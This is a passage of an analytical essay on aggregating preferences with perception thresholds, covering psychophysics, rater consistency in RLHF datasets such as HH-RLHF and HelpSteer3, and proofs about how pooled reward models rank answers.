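The example of a slowly growing pain supports Tännsjö's view. Suppose a pain increases so gradually over an hour that the sufferer can't tell any minute from the next, but the last minute is clearly worse than the first. If every minute has a definite level of pain, the pain must have worsened from one minute to the next at least once without the sufferer noticing.

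A defender of Bergström could deny that pains have definite levels and say that one pain is worse than another only when the sufferer can tell them apart. This position is coherent, but without a number for each minute's pain, a utilitarian has nothing to add up. Anyone who wants to sum utilities therefore has to accept that some unnoticed changes matter.

An unnoticed difference in the world need not matter. If the coffee drinker cares only about taste, learning from a kitchen scale which cup holds more sugar gives her no reason to prefer either. On Ng's view that only effects on feelings ultimately matter, a grain of sugar that changes nobody's feelings has no value, even if a scale can detect it.

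The same question arises for the stolen cent. Losing it may never affect how the donor feels, or it may one day leave the donor a cent short at a shop. We could read the loss of 0.005 thresholds as a 1 in 200 chance of losing a whole threshold. The million donors would then lose about 5,000 thresholds in total on average, and many would lose nothing.

WMP seems harmless partly because the people who lose can't tell that they have lost. But WMP and continuity together imply that a gain of 0.1 thresholds makes the group better off, as the section on Ng's proof showed for two people. Someone who accepts WMP *because* unnoticed changes don't matter should therefore doubt that W is a continuous function of utilities at all, since adding continuity would commit them to a ranking in which unnoticed changes do matter.

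### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One such rule adds up the square roots of people's utilities. A gain of one threshold adds about 0.24 to this total if it goes to someone at 4, and about 0.05 if it goes to someone at 100. The rule therefore ranks giving one threshold to the first person above giving four to the second, but below giving five.

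Ng answers that this discounts benefits to the better off twice. An extra dollar brings a rich person less utility than it brings a poor person, so a sum of utilities already favours giving money to the poor. Giving less weight to the rich person's utility applies the discount again. Ng suspects that the prioritarian intuition is really about income, and that we have it partly because a liking for equality helped our ancestors cooperate. He adds that utility can't have diminishing marginal utility, since one more unit of utility is always worth exactly one unit.

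The reply works against someone who has confused income with well-being. But two people might have the same income while one of them is in constant pain. If a doctor could give either of them a benefit of one threshold, a prioritarian would help the person in pain. This counts nothing twice, because the comparison involves no discount on money. Ng's remark about marginal utility is true by definition, but it concerns what a unit of utility is worth to the person who has it, while the dispute is about how much a group should value that unit.

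Ng also says that giving extra weight to the worse off would violate WMP and Consistency, but a prioritarian would reject both WMP and the indifference half of Consistency.

Prioritarians face a difficulty that the sum avoids, because they need to know who is worse off and thresholds reveal only differences in utility. Adding 50 to one person's utility leaves all that person's choices and thresholds unchanged, but it can turn the worst-off member of a group into the best off. Argenziano and Gilboa consider it an advantage of their approach that they never have to compare one person's misery with another's. They point out that Ng is willing to make such comparisons, so he can't use this difficulty against prioritarians. Being unable to measure who is worse off also doesn't show that it is morally irrelevant.

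The abstract of the 1990 defence criticises a more extreme view, John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst off first. Maximin can require large sacrifices from a majority for a negligible gain to the worst-off person. In a group of a thousand, it would justify taking ten thresholds from each of 999 people to give the other person 0.01 of a threshold, as long as that person remained the worst off. The square-root rule would rule out this trade unless the 999 were almost unimaginably well off, so the criticism doesn't count against prioritarians in general.

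### Ng and Singer's argument and its critic

Someone who doubts equal weights because of these cases still has to answer Ng and Singer's *An Argument for Utilitarianism* (1981). Many utilitarians treat the principle of utility as a first principle, and agree with Bentham that arguing for it is as "impossible as it is needless". Ng and Singer try to derive it from WMP, using the same balanced shifts as Ng's proof. If the derivation is valid, an opponent has to say which premise is false. Besides WMP and thresholds, the derivation assumes continuity and a complete and transitive social ranking, which means that we can rank any two situations consistently once we know everyone's utilities.

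The critic in *Ng and Singer on Utilitarianism* (1983) finds WMP plausible but rejects the derivation. Ng and Singer trace the disagreement to the assumption of a complete and transitive ranking. They accuse the critic of confusing a social ranking in general with a utilitarian one.

The reply is right that assuming a complete and transitive ranking does not presuppose utilitarianism. Ranking situations by their worst-off member also gives such a ranking, and so does the square-root rule. The reply also restricts the claim to a fixed population, since utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average utility when the number of people can change.

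Someone might still deny that the ranking is complete and say that some situations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Continuity would then no longer show that a balanced shift leads to a tie, because a situation that is neither better nor worse than another might be incomparable with it.

Calling (7, 5, 5, 3) incomparable with (5, 5, 5, 5), instead of equally good, would hardly ever affect a decision. Suppose four people start at (5, 5, 5, 5), and in each of two steps half of them gain 1.01 and the other half lose 1. If persons 1 and 2 gain first, and then persons 1 and 3, the result is (7.02, 5.01, 5.01, 3). Both steps are improvements under WMP, so anyone whose strict preferences are transitive must prefer this result to the start. If the gains are 1 and the losses 1.01, the result is (7, 4.99, 4.99, 2.98), which must rank below the start for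 the same reason. The distribution (7, 5, 5, 3) lies between these two results, and we can make the gap between them as narrow as we like by bringing 1.01 closer to 1.

So a critic who accepts WMP has to reject the transitivity of strict preference, as a supporter of majority rule does. A prioritarian can object to WMP itself, because a loss to people who have almost nothing may matter more than a slightly larger gain to people who have plenty, even if those who lose don't notice.

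## Measurements of human discrimination and consistency

In the theorems, each person has a threshold of a definite size. Psychologists have measured thresholds since the nineteenth century, mostly for weights, lights and sounds, and their results bear on whether a threshold can serve as a unit of value. Developers of language models measure how often raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, which bears on whether raters have stable thresholds at all.

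### How psychologists measure a threshold

Fechner described three ways to connect sensations with physical stimuli. One is now known as the method of constant stimuli (*Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*). Suppose an experimenter hands someone a weight of 100 grams and another of 101, 102, 104 or 108 grams, and asks which is heavier. The experimenter repeats each pair many times in random order and records how often the answer is right. If the weights were equal, the person would have to guess and would choose each half the time. As the difference grows, the rate of right answers rises gradually towards 100%. The usual criterion is 75%, halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and 100%.

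The laboratory threshold is a point that the experimenter picks on a smooth curve. A semiorder would instead produce a curve with guesses or ties up to the threshold and right answers every time above it.

Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change is a fixed percentage of the starting amount. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* explains that the law holds whichever point on the psychometric curve we use to define "noticeable".

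Fechner turned this law into a scale of sensation by assuming that every threshold adds the same amount of sensation. If the threshold is 2% of the weight and we start at 100 grams, one threshold takes us to 102 grams, two to about 104 and 35 to about 200. Another 35 take us to 400. Equal steps in sensation correspond to equal ratios of weight, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

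The experiment doesn't test Fechner's assumption, because the person only says which weight is heavier, not how much heavier it feels. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* notes that his critics found several of his assumptions highly problematic. Edgeworth's principle that all just perceivable increments are equal applies the same assumption to pleasure.

### Stevens's evidence against equal thresholds

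In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people directly how strong a sensation was. In his method, magnitude estimation, people assign numbers to stimuli so that a sensation twice as strong gets a number twice as large. The average numbers follow a power law,

perceived intensity = k × (physical intensity)^a,

where the exponent a depends on the sense. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, give exponents from 0.33 for the brightness of a small light to 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips.

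The table compares such ratings with a count of thresholds, assuming for illustration that people notice changes of 2% in both brightness and shock.

| Physical intensity | Thresholds above the start | Brightness rating (a = 0.33) | Shock rating (a = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.26 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.58 | 128 |

The 35 thresholds in the first doubling of the shock add about 10 points to the rating, and the 35 in the second add about 117. If Weber's law and the power law both hold, each threshold raises the rating by a fixed percentage, so a threshold adds more points when the sensation is already stronger. This holds for every exponent, including the one for brightness. Stevens presented his results as a direct refutation of Fechner's logarithmic law.

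Researchers also tried to predict how loud two different sounds would seem by adding up the thresholds for each. These predictions failed, and *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* cites this as another reason to doubt Fechner's approach.

But ratings also have problems. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) cites Roger Shepard's objection that people may convert sensations into numbers in an unknown, distorting way. A person who rates one shock "ten" and another "one" may not feel the first ten times as strongly. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* argues that the method is biased because people find ratios hard.

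Zhou and colleagues try to reconcile the two kinds of measurement. In their model a stimulus of intensity s produces a noisy internal response with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). How well a person detects small changes depends on

sensitivity = |μ′(s)| / σ(s),

which is how fast the mean changes compared with the noise. Weber's law holds if the mean grows with the logarithm of s and the noise stays constant, which is Fechner's case. It also holds if the mean and the noise both grow in proportion to s. Infinitely many combinations fit, so discrimination data alone can't determine the internal scale.

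Zhou and colleagues then assume that ratings report the mean response. Weber's law and Stevens's power law, with any exponent, can both hold if the noise grows in proportion to the mean. The researchers predicted average ratings from discrimination data for five sensory attributes, but they used three adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence. *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination* reports a further test in which five participants both discriminated and rated visual contrast.

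On this account, a threshold is a change just large enough to stand out from the noise, so its size on the internal scale is proportional to σ, and thresholds are equal only where the noise is constant.

This matters for the theorems even when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient notices changes in her pain of at least 10%, and rates a severe pain at 100 and a mild one at 10. One drug would reduce the severe pain to 80, and another would reduce the mild pain to 7. The first reduction spans 2.3 thresholds and the second 3.7, so counting thresholds favours treating the mild pain. But the first drug lowers her rating by 20 points and the second by only 3, and most doctors would presumably treat the severe pain.

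A defender of thresholds could say that the ratings are distorted, and Shepard's objection makes this hard to rule out. One could also define utility as the scale on which all thresholds are equal, as Ng does, and no experiment could refute that definition. But the claim that each unit of this utility matters equally is then a moral premise, which the laboratory evidence does not support.

### Do people's preferences run in circles?

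A semiorder allows intransitive ties, as with the cups of coffee, but never a cycle of strict preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce such cycles. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as segments of a circle. A step of 1/24 is hard to see on a circle, so people might choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize. The difference in chances between the first gamble and the last is obvious, so the same people might choose between those two by the chance of winning.

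Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and had each of them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight tended to prefer each gamble to the next one, which had a smaller prize, but to prefer the last gamble to the first.

The threshold here can produce a cycle because it applies to one feature of a gamble rather than to its total value. A rater could apply the same kind of threshold to answers, choosing the better written one when two answers are close in accuracy and the more accurate one otherwise.

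The strength of the evidence depends on how preference is defined when a person's choices vary. *CurmElo* gives the usual rule: a person prefers a to b if they choose a at least half the time. Preferences that are transitive in this sense satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But 20 choices per pair give only a rough estimate of each rate, so some apparent cycles will be due to chance. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the eight students' choices in 1985 with a more suitable test and found a statistically significant violation for only one student.

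Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in 2011. A person might have a transitive ranking on every occasion, but not always the same one. Suppose someone ranks three gambles in the order a, b, c on a third of occasions, b, c, a on another third and c, a, b on the rest. They choose a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each, just as three voters with these rankings would produce a majority cycle. The model is testable because the three rates can't add up to more than 2, since each ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found many of them consistent with transitive rankings that vary.

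In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) applied both standards to that study's data. They argued that its index of intransitivity was not based on a model of choice. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* concludes from the reanalyses that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

These results support transitive strict preferences, at least for gambles, but they provide little evidence about thresholds, because the model of varying rankings fits many of the studies and contains no ties. That model is also a problem for a sum of utilities, which needs one utility function per person, because it allows a person's ranking to differ from day to day.

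### Agreement between raters

Developers usually report how often two people choose the same answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare answers from this dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts, with ties allowed.

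Other datasets report a kappa statistic, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five raters compared generated drama, with ties allowed, and reached a kappa of 0.558. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs.

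Wang and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.890 after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high reliability. The filtering makes sense if the aim is a clean training signal, but it means we can't use the figure to estimate how much raters differ.

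Even an unfiltered rate doesn't tell us why people disagree. The table compares two imaginary groups who choose between answers a and b.

| Group | Two raters agree | A rater agrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers a, but chooses it only 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three quarters always choose a, one quarter always choose b | 62.5% | 100% |

Both groups produce almost exactly the agreement rate of HH-RLHF. If a company picks *a*, nobody in the first group loses, but a quarter of the raters in the second group do, and a sum of utilities would have to include their losses.

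Raters differ in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, using answers that the researchers had chosen to express different values. For example, one message of comfort after a loss might appeal to faith, while another might be purely secular. Preferences varied widely within every country.

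Ordinary comparisons can hide this variation. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a language model in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Raters who see four secular answers may agree on the best one even if they disagree about religion. For their dataset, Community Alignment, they prompted a model to write diverse answers. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

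*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers. That many ratings show how a population divides over an answer, but not whether any one person would give the same rating again.

### The same rater twice

Separating the two groups in the table requires asking raters the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people who had compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person, and the other did not. After three days, the raters judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

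| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every pair were equally hard and nobody used the tie option, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that people choose their preferred answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We'd expect a higher rate for strong preferences if small differences cause most reversals. But with so few pairs, the gap of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

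The second row is harder to reconcile with a sharp threshold. An answer that seems much better should be well above any threshold, yet people failed to prefer it again about a quarter of the time. (Some of them may have switched to a tie instead of the other answer.)

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that raters were much more stable on a different task, scoring how similar two answers were. When they later saw some pairs again in reversed order, their scores were highly consistent with their earlier ones. Agreement between raters on overall similarity was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a scale similar to kappa) of 0.373. This looks like the second group in the earlier table, where stable people apply different standards. However, similarity ratings aren't preferences, and people may find similarity easier to judge consistently.

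Repeated ratings can also differ because the rater's standards have changed. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one person rate images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were to a neighbouring score. The paper attributes the inconsistencies to shifts in the rater's sensitivity to errors in the images, in effect a moving threshold. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) similarly argues that the public's standards rise over time, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

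Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets where people score content on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they compared the scores the same person gave to nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%.

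The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because it comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt should score as more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, a person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of the same request at 0.

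Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored identical exchanges differently. They judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real preference to report. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the sample doesn't show how common such ratings are.

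The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much, so strict raters may look more reliable than they are. Filtering by consistency could then remove lenient views as well as noise.

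Wu tested whether people notice when an experimenter swaps their choice. The 50 participants chose between two answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the wrong answer. This is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable, but weaker evidence about thresholds, because participants saw only one answer at that point and had to remember the other. A person who misses the swap might still choose their original answer again if both were on the screen.

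### Inattention can look like a wide threshold

Suppose a rater answers at random on 60% of items, because of boredom or haste, and reads the rest carefully. When one answer is far better, the rater chooses it every time they pay attention and half the time otherwise:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

This rater never reaches 75%, however large the difference in quality, and so has no 75% threshold. An analyst might conclude that the rater can hardly tell good answers from bad, even though the rater always gets large differences right when actually judging them.

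Milder inattention makes the threshold look wider. The table assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model when attentive and that the group weights each rater by 1/threshold, as in Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem.

| Share of items answered at random | Highest possible rate | Measured 75% threshold | Weight compared with an attentive rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.10 | 1 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.47 | 0.75 |
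| 40% | 80% | 2.40 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 70% | none | undefined |

Although all four raters care equally about the answers, the one who guesses on 40% of items gets less than half the weight because of those guesses.

Asking the rater again doesn't distinguish inattention from difficulty in judging a small difference. A rater who guesses on 60% of items repeats their choice 58% of the time when the difference is large. So does a fully attentive rater who chooses the better answer 70% of the time because the difference is small. Pairs with very large differences can separate the two, because an attentive rater will choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time and an inattentive one won't.

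Attention checks serve this purpose, but a lenient pass mark lets a lot of inattention through. With two options per check, a rater who guesses on half of them still averages 75%. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about inattention by reporting that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompts. This makes general carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't exclude lapses on dull items such as a chatbot's greeting.

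### What a tie means

Chatbot Arena gives visitors four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that draws make up 30% to 40% of votes across three such datasets. Leaving draws out when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of future votes by 1% to 3%, whereas counting them should have helped if a draw meant that two models were equally good. Draws were also 1.37 times as common on very easy questions and 1.35 times as common on questions with objective answers.

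Many of these draws are probably between answers that visitors can tell apart but have no reason to rank, as when both models correctly name the capital of France. Such draws don't measure how finely visitors discriminate.

The tie rate also depends on which pairs people see and who is judging. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened its pairs for substantial differences, and 148 of its 821 judgments (18%) were ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some raters never used the tie option and others used it for up to 25.7% of pairs. Raters who reported more ties agreed less with the consensus. A rater who reports no ties may perceive very fine differences, or may dislike the tie option and guess.

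Even without a tie button, the people who manage raters can affect how strong the raters' preferences appear. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one company mostly called an answer "better", while those from another more often chose "slightly better". They suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, though the second company's prompts may also have been easier. Thresholds derived from such labels may therefore reflect the instructions raters were given.

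### Cycles among three answers

A cycle among answers would be direct evidence against a semiorder, but the largest datasets can't contain one. Wang and colleagues collected only two answers per prompt. In Community Alignment, people pick the best of four answers, which gives three comparisons with the same winner. To find a cycle, a researcher needs one rater to judge every pair among at least three answers.

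*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These rates can't be used as estimates for human raters.

They also don't show that the models have circular preferences. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with three answers spaced 1.1 units of reward apart. The judge picks the better of two neighbours 75% of the time and the best over the worst 90% of the time. When it compares all three pairs, its choices form a cycle 11% of the time, even though the rewards are transitive. The rate falls to about 0.3% if the gaps are three times as large, and is 25% if the judge chooses at random.

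A cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing how close the answers are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that if many items are equally spaced, nearly all Bradley-Terry cycles come from items close together in the ranking. The number of cycles grows linearly with the number of items, while the number of triples grows with its cube. A low cycle rate over a large collection may therefore just reflect the number of triples that are easy to rank.

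*ELSPR* (2025) offers two explanations for cycles in language-model judges. The differences between answers may be below the judge's just-noticeable difference, or the answers may be better in different respects, as with Tversky's gambles. A semiorder allows for forced guesses between indistinguishable answers but not for conflicting criteria, because no single utility function then describes the judge. A tie option would help distinguish the two explanations, since a judge who follows a semiorder could report small differences as ties and would then never produce a cycle.

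### How much of the semiorder is left

Even the condition that nobody prefers an option to itself fails in some experiments. Wu cites a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. A company can cancel out such position effects by randomising the order of answers, so this failure matters little.

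Transitive strict preference has better support, if we allow a person's ranking to vary between occasions. The evidence comes mostly from choices between gambles and similar options, not from raters comparing answers. Scott and Suppes's other two conditions concern comparisons among up to four options. Testing them on raters would require one person to make several judgments within the same set of answers, with ties allowed. HelpSteer3 has only two answers per prompt, so it doesn't provide those judgments.

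A sharp, permanent threshold has the least support. Laboratory curves rise gradually, a rater's standards can change within months, and people don't always repeat even strong preferences.

We can still get a semiorder from noisy choices if we say that a rater prefers x to y when they would choose x more than 75% of the time. If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, this gives exactly a semiorder with a threshold of ln 3. But this definition assumes that raters pay attention. The rater who guesses on 60% of items would count as indifferent between a correct answer and gibberish, and under WMP would never count as opposing anything.

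## Mathematical analysis of pooled reward models

Companies usually train language models on raters' choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In the standard version, they fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons and ignore who made them. If each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, we can work out how this pooled reward model ranks answers and compare that ranking with the one given by a sum of utilities.

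### Adding log-odds counts thresholds

Give rater i a utility function uᵢ and a noise scale sᵢ, which is larger for raters whose choices are less predictable:

Pᵢ(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))/sᵢ)).

The log-odds of choosing a are then the utility gap divided by sᵢ. The 75% threshold, which lies at log-odds of ln 3 (about 1.10), is therefore sᵢ ln 3 units of utility, and

log-odds of a over b = ln 3 × (number of thresholds by which a exceeds b).

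The sum of all the raters' log-odds is ln 3 times the sum of their gains and losses in thresholds. The factor ln 3 is the same for every pair of answers, so total log-odds and Ng's sum give the same ranking. A detection rate other than 75% would change only the factor. Log-odds also fix the spacing of utility inside a threshold, which Ng's theorem requires and which can't be determined from people's threshold judgments.

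### Pooling adds up choices instead

Pooled data include each rater's choice but not their log-odds. If a company shows the same pair of answers once to each of many raters, the share who choose answer a will be close to the average of their individual probabilities of choosing it. The table shows three equally common types of rater.

| | Log-odds of a over b | Thresholds | Chance of choosing a |
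|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +1.2 | +1.09 | 76.9% |
| Type 2 | +1.2 | +1.09 | 76.9% |
| Type 3 | −4 | −3.64 | 1.8% |
| Group | sum −1.6 | sum −1.46 | average 51.8% |

The sum favours b, but most of the pooled choices favour a. Strengthening type 3's preference for b would hardly change this, because a rater contributes at most one vote to each comparison. If type 3 never chose a, the pooled rate of choosing a would still be 51.2%.

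Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a more extreme example. For 70% of users, an option is better than the alternative by 1 on the log-odds scale, and for the other 30% it is worse by M. The pooled choices favour the option however large M is. Since 1 is less than ln 3, the 70% don't notice their gain, but the other 30% may notice an enormous loss.

WMP does not apply to either example, because somebody notices a loss in both. When it does apply, pooled choices always satisfy it. Suppose the number of raters is even, at least half of them notice that a is better, and nobody notices that b is better. The raters who notice choose a more than 75% of the time, and the others choose it at least 25% of the time, so the average is above 50%. If the number is odd, Ng's extra clause ensures that one more rater chooses a at least half the time, so the average is again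 above 50%.

Pooled win rates are also continuous in the raters' utilities. They escape Ng's theorem because they need not give a transitive ranking. Suppose three raters have these utilities, measured in log-odds:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Raters 1 and 3 each choose a over b 73.1% of the time, and rater 2 does so 11.9% of the time, so the pooled rate is 52.7%. The same calculation gives 52.7% for b over c and for c over a. The sum of utilities is 3 for every answer, so it ranks them equally.

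The six-step chain from the section on Ng's proof also produces a cycle. At each step, two raters gain 1.1 thresholds and two lose 1, and 51.0% of pooled choices favour the step. But three of the four raters are 1.8 thresholds worse off at the end, and only 34.1% of pooled choices favour the end over the start. A company that follows pooled choices one step at a time would therefore reach an outcome that the same raters reject.

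One could defend averaging probabilities as a form of utilitarianism in its own right. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, apply a Pareto principle to how often people choose things. If everyone would choose A more often than B, a planner must do so too, and the planner must also respect some other statements about probabilities on which everyone agrees. They prove that a planner satisfies this principle exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the individuals'. This approach doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, and they use it to justify judging price changes by the median person's gain instead of the mean gain.

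Their theorem supports pooling for a planner who chooses at random, and who in the first example would pick option a 51.8% of the time. It does not justify a company always picking a because 51.8% is more than half. The theorem also allows unequal weights, and it gives type 3 no way to show that its loss is larger than the others' gains.

### One reward function ranks by Borda score

A reward model can't reproduce a cycle, because it gives each answer a single number. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the fitted rewards instead rank answers by Borda score, the average rate at which an answer beats the others, if data are unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally often and the reward function is unrestricted. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input,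 such as the rater's identity.

The reason is short. At the best fit, nudging any single reward up or down can't improve the fit, and this requires the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, to equal the observed one:

sum over c of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = sum over c of the observed rate of a over c.

If r(a) is greater than r(b), every term on the left is larger for a than for b, so the sum on the right is also larger for a, and a has the higher Borda score.

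Replacing pairwise win rates with a single reward can break WMP. Suppose two raters judge three answers, with utilities again in log-odds. Rater 1 has a = 7.2, b = 6 and c = 0. Rater 2 has a = −0.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0. Rater 1 prefers a to b by 1.2, which is more than ln 3, and rater 2 prefers b to a by 1.0, which is less. Half the raters therefore notice that a is better and none notice that b is better, so WMP requires a to rank above b. The sum of utilities also ranks a above b, by 6.7 to 6.5.

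| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 76.9% | 26.9% | 51.9% |
| a over c | 99.9% | 37.8% | 68.8% |
| b over c | 99.8% | 62.2% | 81.0% |

The average win rate is 60.4% for a and 64.6% for b, so the reward model ranks b first. The fitted rewards are about 1.03 for a, 1.16 for b and 0 for c. These rewards imply that a beats b 46.9% of the time, but a actually wins 51.9% of the time.

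Applying WMP to a reward model in this way is an inference from Ng's condition. The example also illustrates a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues do prove, that a fitted reward can contradict the raters' average utility even when the majority of choices agrees with average utility on every pair.

They also explain what goes wrong by showing that the Borda score applies a function to each rater's utility and averages the results over raters. In their noiseless version, the function gives the share of all answers that the rater finds worse. With Bradley-Terry noise, it gives the rater's average chance of choosing an answer with that utility over one from the whole set. A pooled reward model therefore does rank answers by a sum, but the sum is of transformed utilities, and the other answers in the set determine the transformations.

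In the example, rater 1 prefers both a and b to c so strongly that the step from 6 to 7.2 barely changes how often they beat c. Rater 2's smaller step, from 0.5 to −0.5, cuts the win rate against c from 62% to 38%. Rater 1's gain of 1.2 therefore adds 0.18 to the total, while rater 2's loss of 1.0 subtracts 0.24.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters under a Borda rule can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here, rater 1 could exploit c's effect on the outcome by always claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's average win rate from 64.6% to 39.6% and put a first.

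The company can also change the ranking without changing anyone's answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that pooled data fit a Bradley-Terry model only if the odds for each pair are a ratio of two numbers, one for each answer. For three answers, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must then add up to zero. In the example they add up to 0.73, so the pooled data don't fit the model, even though each rater's answers fit it exactly.

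Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward function fits, training finds the closest compromise, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If raters in the example saw the pair a and b more than about 3.2 times as often as each of the other pairs, the compromise would fit that pair more closely and rank a first.

### Simple reward functions can overrule everyone

An unrestricted reward model at least satisfies weak Pareto, because the Borda score does. Real reward models compute scores from features of an answer. This lets them score answers that no rater has seen, but it restricts the scores they can give.

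Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest restriction, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features. They test weak Pareto, which they call Pareto optimality, and pairwise majority consistency, but not WMP. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's verdicts form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce. They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model violates both conditions, as does minimising a wide range of similar loss functions.

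Their counterexample for weak Pareto starts with three answers with two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Some raters value the sum of the features and rank the answers a, b, c. Others prefer less of the first feature and rank them c, b, a. If two thirds of the raters are of the first type, the best-fitting reward is about 0.47 times the first feature, with no weight on the second.

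Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer, close enough to the original that the copies hardly affect the fit. Let the copy of c have slightly less of the first feature than c and more of the second, with the gain larger than the loss. Raters of the first type prefer the copy because its features have a higher sum, and raters of the second type prefer it because it has less of the first feature. The reward model still ranks the copy below c.

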